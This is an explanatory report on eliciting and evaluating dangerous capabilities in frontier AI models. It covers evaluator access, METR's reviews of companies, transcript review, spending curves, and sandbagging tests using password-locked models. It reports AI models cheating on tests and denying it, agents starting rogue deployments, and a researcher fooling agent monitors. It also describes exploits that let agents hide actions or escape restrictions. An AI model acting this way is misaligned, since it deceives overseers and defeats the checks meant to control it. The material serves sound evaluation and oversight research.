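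The Code is more definite about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs.

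If a full run takes two days, and reading the transcripts and repairing the harness takes one more, a team can complete one cycle in five days and six in 20. With only one cycle, the team may discover a crashed tool but have no time to test the repair. During a longer evaluation, though, the company may keep training the model. Repeating a small part of the test on the final checkpoint would show whether the earlier results still apply.

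### Models in use before release

An outside team that waits for a release may be testing a model that the company's own staff have already replaced. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal research between August and October 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased models that METR learned about. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Staff who used the most capable one rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

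Including unreleased models also changed an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the rate of improvement at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR got 1.9 after including models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but a higher estimate is what one would expect if the public models lag behind the unreleased ones.

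Internal agents can also have better harnesses, wider permissions and much more time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured, so the company paused access and wrote new tests. The failures were unwanted actions rather than newly discovered skills, but a short test can miss skills for the same reason, because it gives the model no chance to show what it could do over several days.

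To make a claim about internal agents, testers therefore need access to the model and set-up that staff use. They also need to date the claim, because a result from June is weak evidence about agents that run on a model from September.

### METR's review of four companies

METR tried to supply this kind of evidence in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

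METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

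The second half of that conclusion is an inability claim. METR's evidence for it included six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an adversary's moves.

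Low scores on stealth raise the same problem as Google DeepMind's tests, since a model with something to hide would have a reason to score low. METR could address this better than most outsiders because it could read the raw reasoning, ask how the companies had trained it and study real incidents. METR says this depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Its summary of what the companies provided doesn't mention fine-tuning, which would have been another way to check whether the models were holding back.

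A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting as a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but planned the attacks in private notes. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had monitored those notes as it monitors a model's reasoning. METR therefore inferred that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. This inference holds only while models have to write down their plans, which is why the information about architecture mattered so much.

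The companies had no right to approve the final report, though they received a draft a week before publication. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company had approved some of its information for release, it could also leave the exercise without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew.

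METR says its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The report is good evidence about the four companies as a group, but not about which of them had the more dangerous models or the weaker safeguards. It also dates quickly, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

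### What METR learned inside Anthropic

In its second exercise, from 12 August to 29 October, METR looked only at Anthropic and asked how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some sensitive subjects were off limits.

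METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Like a finding that a model lacks a capability, this is a claim of absence, and even with this much access METR had little confidence in it, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived.

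METR compared the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The comparison wasn't a test of dangerous capabilities, but it shows how far published documents can differ from what a company knows. Someone who had only the public report could not have discovered the understatement by testing released models.

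Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It accepts that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

### The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

Most outside evaluations give access to a single model shortly before release. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June:

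- programming access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version
- the model's raw chains of thought
- a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to the questionnaire from the February–March exercise

METR doesn't define "railfree". OpenAI used the same word for the version that SecureBio tested with the biological content filters off. It is unclear from that description whether OpenAI had also removed the model's refusal training. If it removed only the filters, the model could still refuse, and evaluators would need to report the number of refusals alongside a low score on a harmful task. If it had trained the model to comply, evaluators would need to check for side effects of that training. An evaluator who receives a version called "railfree" should ask what the company changed in the model's weights and in the surrounding system, such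 as its filters.

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's highest risk level for self-improvement. METR didn't consider its own main measurement robust, because the result depended so heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is reasonable evidence about a typical new model, but it can't show that a particular model is an exception.

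The listed access includes neither fine-tuning nor weights, so the evaluation also can't show what someone who stole the model could do with it after further training. METR concentrated on capability, not alignment. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this openness suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would want to know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid the monitors. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

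METR's list of evaluations also includes one of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. The list marks both evaluations as partnerships with the developer, a label that could cover very different terms. For example, an evaluator might have programming access to one version of a model for ten business days, half the period in the EU Code, and run five long tasks. If the model solves any of them, the evaluator knows that it can do that task.

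If the model fails all five tasks, its true success rate $p$ on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 45%, the 95% upper limit found by solving $(1-p)^5 = 0.05$. One success in five would raise the limit to about 66%, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the model passes a 50% threshold. Repeating the same five tasks would make those results more reliable but wouldn't show how the model does on other tasks.

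On these terms, the evaluator also couldn't compare versions of the model to find out how much refusal training lowered the score. Without the model's raw reasoning, it would be harder to tell whether the model gave up or got stuck. Five tasks could still be enough to spot a large change from the previous model, if the evaluator had given that model the same tasks in the same harness.

### Working inside the company

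Company staff already have most of the access in the first table, but they depend on the release going well and can share blind spots. Outside researchers with the same access could bring different methods and have less reason to accept a convenient result. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* (2026).

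OpenAI had already tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for Codex agents to escape their restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

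In August, three outside researchers also spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's account, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions mentioned in the text.

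These visits were about monitoring and misbehaviour, so they don't show that employee-level access improves capability tests. It should, because someone inside can see which harness the staff use, read transcripts of real work and ask an engineer why a tool keeps crashing. But access to documents and code doesn't necessarily include permission to run or train the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A team testing for a hidden capability would want the same access, and permission to fine-tune the models.

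### The case against wide access

Companies have good reasons to be careful, because each type of access carries different risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, though the model reveals little about how its developer built it. Log-probabilities are of little use in an attack, but researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator with access to gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust a model) and the model's full internal activity might recover some of its weights. Results from tests of the safeguards would help anyone trying to get past them.

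Evaluators who work with several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a related argument about publication in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says revealing exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a plausible reason to keep the methods secret, but secrecy also helps Anthropic against its competitors, and outsiders can't judge which redactions the argument justifies.

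Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with measures that other industries already use. An interface can offer fine-tuning and some internal measurements while the weights stay on the company's servers. Companies can issue accounts that expire automatically, give each evaluator only the access their work needs, and log who opened what. A single liaison and a standard agreement would save both sides time. OpenAI's pilot followed a strict version of this approach, with escorts and company laptops that never left the building.

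Some of the technical remedies are less ready. A *secure enclave* is protected hardware that can run an evaluation without showing either side the other's secrets, but it requires everyone involved to be online at the same time. *Zero-knowledge proofs* would let a company prove a fact about its model or data without revealing the underlying material. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

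None of this settles what happens when a company dislikes a finding. The four arrangements gave companies different kinds of control.

| Exercise | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post |
| Four companies, February–March 2026 | No approval of the report, but companies could redact their own information or leave silently |
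| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July–August 2026 | Evaluators published only a broad summary, OpenAI could redact it, and they couldn't disclose the redactions independently |
| Anthropic research, August–October 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had and whether findings depended on it |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was only to check for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts model access and free usage from companies, and a company that disliked a report could offer less of both next time.

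It helps to give the company advance notice instead of a veto and to state whether redactions affected the conclusions, but readers still cannot check the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version of the Anthropic report, which would let someone outside the company see it without revealing it to competitors. A legal right of access would also make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill.

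Until then, evaluators need a contract, agreed before the first run, that lets them publish the threshold, the elicitation budget, the versions tested and the verdict, whatever it is. The company can still keep the harmful transcripts and its training methods private. If it refuses these terms and the evaluator later publishes nothing, that could mean the model passed, the model failed or the work was never finished.

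## Eliciting without training: transcripts, prompts, tools and compute

Once a team has a suitable model and enough access, it makes sense to try raising the score first with methods that don't change the model's weights. These are usually cheaper than training, and a trained model will still fail if its tools crash. The team first reads transcripts and fixes what went wrong, then improves the prompts and tools, and finally uses more compute on each task.

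The team first splits its tasks into two sets, tuning everything on one and measuring the result on the other, because a prompt adjusted to particular tasks tends to work better on those tasks than on new ones. Suppose a team has 200 security tasks, 100 for tuning and 100 for the result, and has already fixed its threshold at 50%.

### Sorting the runs

In an invented example, the scoring script marks 20 of 100 runs on the tuning set as solved. The team reads all 100 transcripts, including the successes, since some of those may be cheats. It sorts the runs without an honest solution by the first thing that prevented one, then fixes what it can and runs those tasks again.

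| What the transcript showed | Runs | Solved honestly after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 16 | 16 |
| Cheating that the script marked as success | 4 | 1 |
| Broken environment | 24 | 7 |
| Refusal | 10 | 2 |
| Low effort | 14 | 4 |
| Apparent inability | 32 | Not rerun |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

Without the cheats, the model's first score is 16%. Repairing the broken environments adds 7 solved tasks and raises the score to 23%. If the team had dropped the 24 broken runs instead, it would have reported 16 out of 76, or 21%. That figure assumes the broken tasks were as hard as the others, but they were slightly easier. The remaining repairs raise the score to 30%. If the model still refuses 5 tasks after the team rewords them, the team can say only that the score would be between 30% and 35%.

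If a run crashes, rerunning it gives the model its first fair attempt. But rerunning a task because the model made little effort gives it an extra attempt, which can raise the score by luck. Once the team has settled on a prompt, it should therefore run the whole set of tasks again, with the same number of attempts at each.

METR (2024) published guidelines that sort a model's failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and have little to do with the model's underlying ability. They include bugs, refusals and most kinds of low effort. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

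Low effort is the hardest category to separate from inability. METR treats giving up with most of the allowance left as a spurious failure, but treats abandoning each approach too quickly as a tradeoff. It suggests two signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct it, and it recurs in the same direction. A model that always assumes a task should be easy fits this description, while one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty probably has poor judgment.

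Under the guidelines, a team can fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success takes the least work, and if the score still falls below the threshold, the team can skip the reruns. In the example, this method would add all 48 broken, refused and low-effort runs to the 16 genuine successes. The score would be 64%, which is over the threshold, although the model solved only 13 of those 48 tasks once the team had repaired the runs. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

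METR also lists warning signs in the scores. Success should fall as tasks get harder, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional success on very hard ones suggests lucky guessing. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task could mean the environment sometimes crashes or the instructions have two reasonable readings. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether that model gets roughly the score people expect.

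These guidelines are a useful starting point, but METR called them informed guesses when it published them. It had not yet run a full evaluation using them or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

### Using a model to read transcripts

Reading 100 transcripts is manageable, but a large evaluation can produce thousands. NIST, the US standards agency, found that AI models reviewing transcripts worked best when their instructions included concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. It also recommends giving the reviewer information about the solution. A reviewer judging effort needs this to tell whether the tested model came close to the right answer and then stopped.

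Anthropic's scan of 1,000 transcripts from four versions of Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, was large enough to find a fault that affects every version and every test, but it could have missed a narrower one.

Suppose the 1,000 transcripts had come equally from four versions and 25 tests, giving 10 for each combination. If one version refused 20% of the tasks in one test, the chance that the sample would contain none of those refusals is $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$. It would most likely contain one or two, which someone looking only at overall rates could dismiss. To support a claim about virology, a team would do better to read every failed virology run than to sample from all the tests.

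The grader can also overlook evidence in the transcript. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or chose to fail, unless the reasoning shows which, and a grader from the same model family may find the same bad reasoning convincing. Separately, a scan for refusal and sandbagging may not flag broken runs, such as those where the scoring script rejects correct answers, because the model's behaviour in them looks fine.

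Even an accurate scan doesn't show how much a repair would raise the score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at AISI, similarly notes that pass rates don't show how many more tasks a model could solve with further engineering. To find out, the team has to make the change and run the tasks again.

### Prompts, examples, harness and tools

The hypothetical team now has 32 tasks that the model seemed unable to do, plus others that it still failed after the faults were repaired. Better instructions may help with some of them. The team can ask the model to break the task into parts, list several possible attacks before choosing one, and check its work before submitting. The team can also put a worked example in the prompt, taken from neither set of tasks. A good example shows how to use the tools and how long to keep going, which a general instruction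 often fails to convey.

METR's minimum is a harness that lets the model reason step by step, use a command line and see the results, and keep track of a long task when the record no longer fits in its context (the text it can take in at once). Failures on the tuning set indicate what else to add. For example, a model that keeps losing passwords it found earlier needs a notes file, and one that misreads web pages may need a better browser.

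The AI Security Institute summarises a similar protocol in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Under its checklist, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot before the main experiment. They then fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. This record is just as useful to someone judging a claim that a model lacks a capability, because it shows what the team tried.

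AISI's techniques include having several copies of a model criticise one another's work, and generating many answers and choosing the best. It also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources. A novice might have a plain chat window, while a well-funded group could build a custom harness and run many copies at once. AISI can set an elicitation budget and report a score for each kind of attacker.

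How much these methods help varies widely. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have. This large effect is a poor guide to the gain on a particular test, because the model may already have a good harness or may lack an essential piece of knowledge.

Changing the evaluation software sometimes makes little difference. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using a new set of tasks and Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. Most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. But the tasks changed at the same time and the intervals can be wide, so the software could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

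A reader can't tell from a score whether the harness was any good. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a short checklist for AI companies, suggests that a company with a secret harness also run the same model in the strongest relevant open-source harness and compare the results. The company could also run its harness on a public benchmark and compare its score with other people's.

### Tuning on one set and reporting on another

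Trying many prompts on the same tasks makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on its 100 tuning tasks, and all of them have a true success rate of 35%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate on average, or

$$35 + 1.87 \times 4.8 \;\approx\; 44\%.$$

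The team would appear to have gained 9 points by finding a better prompt, even though all 20 are equally good. In practice the gain from luck is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same tasks and the errors in their scores are partly shared. Running the chosen prompt on the other 100 tasks removes this gain from luck.

In our example, the best combination of prompt, harness and tools scores 40% on the tuning set and 35% on the test set. This 5-point difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 7 points. A 20-point gap would suggest that the team had fitted its harness too closely to the tuning tasks. In that case, METR advises trying a less closely fitted harness, because the close fit may be lowering the test score.

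METR's guidelines allow evaluators to stop tuning once they have fixed all spurious failures on the tuning set and dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important ones. On the test set, they still fix spurious failures but leave real ones alone. They explain in writing why they counted each failed run as a failure, so that an outsider can check their classification.

Finally, evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might still find one within a week, and suggests having another team try.

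METR now follows much the same sequence. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a small tuning set to choose among several harnesses, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

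Newer guidance hasn't replaced these protocols for agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves harness design and test environment set-up to other publications, including METR's protocol and a NIST document.

### Attempts, computation and the spending curve

After fixing the prompt and harness, the team spends more on each task, either by running more attempts or by letting each attempt run longer. A *spending curve* shows how the score changes as spending rises, with each step along the horizontal axis doubling the cost. The following results are for the 100 test tasks.

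| Spending per task | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts of the same length | 35% | 39% | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| One attempt with a larger allowance | 35% | 38% | 41% | 44% | 47% |

The score flattens at 42% when a team buys only more attempts, but it keeps rising by 3 points with each doubling when the team spends the same money on longer attempts. A team that saw only the first curve might conclude that the model had reached its limit. Each curve covers only one way of spending money on a model, so the team should plot at least these two.

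If the score rises by $b$ points per doubling and has reached $S$ at a cost of $c$, the cost of reaching the threshold $\tau$ is roughly

$$c_{\tau} \;=\; c \times 2^{(\tau - S)/b}.$$

For the longer attempts this gives $32 \times 2^{(50-47)/3} = \$64$. Someone with twice the team's budget could probably get the model over the threshold, so the team should claim the capability is absent only at $32 per task or less. If the curve stood at 42% and rose by only half a point per doubling, the formula would give about $2 million per task. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because a curve can bend or jump, but it shows that spending more in the same way is unlikely to work.

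A single doubling of spending is not enough to judge whether a curve is flat. Suppose that between $16 and $32 the model solves 5 new tasks and loses 2. The net gain is 3 tasks with a standard error of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$, which could easily be noise. Over the whole range, the model might gain 16 tasks and lose 4, a net gain of 12 with a standard error of about 4.5, which is clear evidence that spending helps. To call a curve flat, a team needs several doublings with almost no gain, and enough tasks to detect a gain if there were one.

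The transcripts can also help show whether a larger token allowance would help. It might still help if 20 of the 53 remaining failures end because the model ran out of tokens, but probably won't if nearly all of them end with the model repeating the same steps without progress.

More attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. METR found that on tasks taking a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. But six failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

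The team doesn't need a new experiment for every number of attempts. If it makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts at a task, the estimated chance of at least one success in 5 attempts is about 45%. Averaging this estimate over all the tasks gives one point on the curve for repeated attempts. If an attacker couldn't tell which attempt had worked, the team should instead have the model choose one answer to submit and score only that answer.

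The horizontal axis should show money or tokens rather than mode names such as "standard" and "extended", because a mode that uses more computation can be worse value, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's was on security tests. A flat curve doesn't rule out the model deliberately hiding the ability, since more attempts give it no reason to stop.

### When a model cheats

Pushing a model to try harder can also produce false successes. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in ReAct, its simple standard harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

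METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task (in human expert time) at which it would succeed half the time. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, with $h$ for the time horizon and $k$ for the steepness of the curve,

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}.$$

The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating runs.

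| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates can differ so much because the results on the longest tasks depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model honestly succeeds on two of the ten longest tasks in a test, honestly fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate on those tasks is 20% if cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 50% if they are left out, though the last figure comes from only four tasks. Because the time horizon is where the fitted curve crosses 50%, a change in the results for the longest tasks can move it a long way. After METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

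The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheats as successes would make Sol's time horizon more than 20 times longer.

None of the three rules gives the model's true ability. Counting cheats as failures can understate its skill, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Before claiming that the model lacks an ability, the team should treat those tasks as unresolved, close the loophole and run them again. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so stating the rules more clearly before the rerun may also help.

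Some cheating is evidence of another dangerous skill. A model that extracts hidden test information by putting exploits in its submissions has shown some ability to attack software, even if the task was meant to measure programming. The team should record this evidence separately from the programming score.

Cheating was common in a July 2026 AISI study that ran five leading models through 475 tests each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five models cheated. They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions, probed the evaluation software and attacked systems unrelated to the task. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat. AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how a company trained a model than on the model's ability, so cheating could make a weaker model look stronger than one that cheats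 less.

When AISI asked models about wrongdoing, they admitted it less than half the time. At that rate, if a model cheated in 24 of its 475 runs, asking it would miss at least 12 of them. Reading the chain of thought wasn't enough either, because some models wrote almost no reasoning about the relevant step. Others considered whether an action was cheating and did it anyway. AISI combines manual review with a monitoring model, and METR similarly combines models, keyword searches and human reviewers.

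A broken environment can also lead to cheating. In a misconfigured test that had no solution, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A team that fixes its environments first will probably see fewer such cases.

A company that wants a low score might wrongly dismiss an inconvenient success as a cheat or a memorised answer. METR's guidelines therefore require specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution, and not just a high score, before evaluators exclude a task. Evaluators can alter and rerun a task because of a suspicious success only if they find a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task is much easier than they had thought.

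### Tasks without an automatic score

Better models also make it harder to find suitable tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' abilities relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

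The models did worse where success required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, so a real weakness in judgment is plausible.

A poor result on such a task still needs the same investigation as a failed hacking run. The models might lack the judgment to design a useful evaluation, or they might not know what METR's staff would find useful. A team could test this by giving the models background on current research needs and several good evaluations, with comments on why they worked. If the new designs were still poor, lack of context would be a less likely explanation.

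Spending curves take much more work to produce when people have to judge the attempts. With an automatic score, a team can check 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks with almost no human effort. If a person needs an hour to judge each attempt, that takes 1,600 hours. Having the model submit only its best attempt at each task would cut the work to 100 hours, but a model with poor judgment may discard the best answer. A team can check for this by having people judge all 16 attempts on a few tasks. If they often find a better answer than the one the model submitted, its low score is partly due to poor selection.

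## Eliciting by training

At $32 per task, the hypothetical team's model solves 47% of the security tasks, just short of the 50% threshold. Better prompts and more spending can't show whether the model is holding back on the tasks it fails. With a prompt, the team only asks for the model's best work, and the model can still refuse or make a weak attempt. Training changes the weights that produce its answers, so it can make good answers more likely even if the model had been avoiding them. Training is therefore the stronger test, provided the developer allows fine-tuning.

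In *supervised fine-tuning*, the team collects tasks paired with good answers, called demonstrations, and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need someone who can produce good answers, only a person or program that can recognise them.

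Both methods can fail, so if the score stays at 47% after training, the team needs to know how likely the training was to bring out a hidden ability if the model had one.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers study this with *password-locked models*, in which they have hidden an ability themselves and so know that it is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Since the score with the password shows how much there is to recover, the recovered share is

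$$r \;=\; \frac{S_{\text{after training}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}} .$$

For example, a model might score 20% without the password and 60% with it. If training raises the score without the password to 50%, it has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

The researchers locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions. They used separate problems for locking the ability, recovering it and measuring the result, so a model couldn't score well by memorising the demonstrations.

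On the tasks with longer answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Scores came close to those with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to create the hidden ability for that task, so the model's hidden explanations were probably better than the ones used as demonstrations. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers instead, they recovered nearly all the hidden performance on every task.

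Unlocking one ability often unlocked others. Training on one area of mathematics recovered the rest, and training on programming or mathematics alone usually recovered both in a model locked on both. This often worked even when each area had its own password, though less consistently across multiple-choice subjects. Demonstrations from outside the locked areas did much less. A team that doesn't want to write demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks could therefore try training on milder tasks of the same kind. It can't rely on this, though, because Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden all these abilities in much the same way.

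Training on demonstrations works less well when the demonstrations are poor. Password-locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed it but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, however many answers they trained on. They may have outperformed Llama 7B because copying its exact mistakes was harder than solving some of the problems. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is worst when a model is better at the task than anyone who could write a demonstration.

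Abilities hidden by something other than a password may be harder to recover. A password is a very simple rule for when to perform well, and the researchers had specifically trained the strong behaviour into the model, which may have made it easier to recover. They partly checked this with small models on a toy task. Models that had learned the password lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had learned it through later fine-tuning, although the total was still small. Extra demonstrations are a small burden compared with a wrong conclusion, so a team should use many more than the handful that worked in these experiments.

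Experiments with password-locked models also test only whether a method recovers abilities that some prompt could have brought out. They don't show how much an attacker could gain from better tools or from a long training run that adds new skills.

### Training compared with prompts and steering

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers made the lock harder to open with a method based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted answers. They tried to recover the hidden ability from these models and from ordinary password-locked ones, using several methods:

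- *few-shot prompting*, which puts solved examples in the prompt
- *prefilling*, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer
- *activation steering*, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity while it works
- training the model not to refuse
- supervised fine-tuning on correct answers

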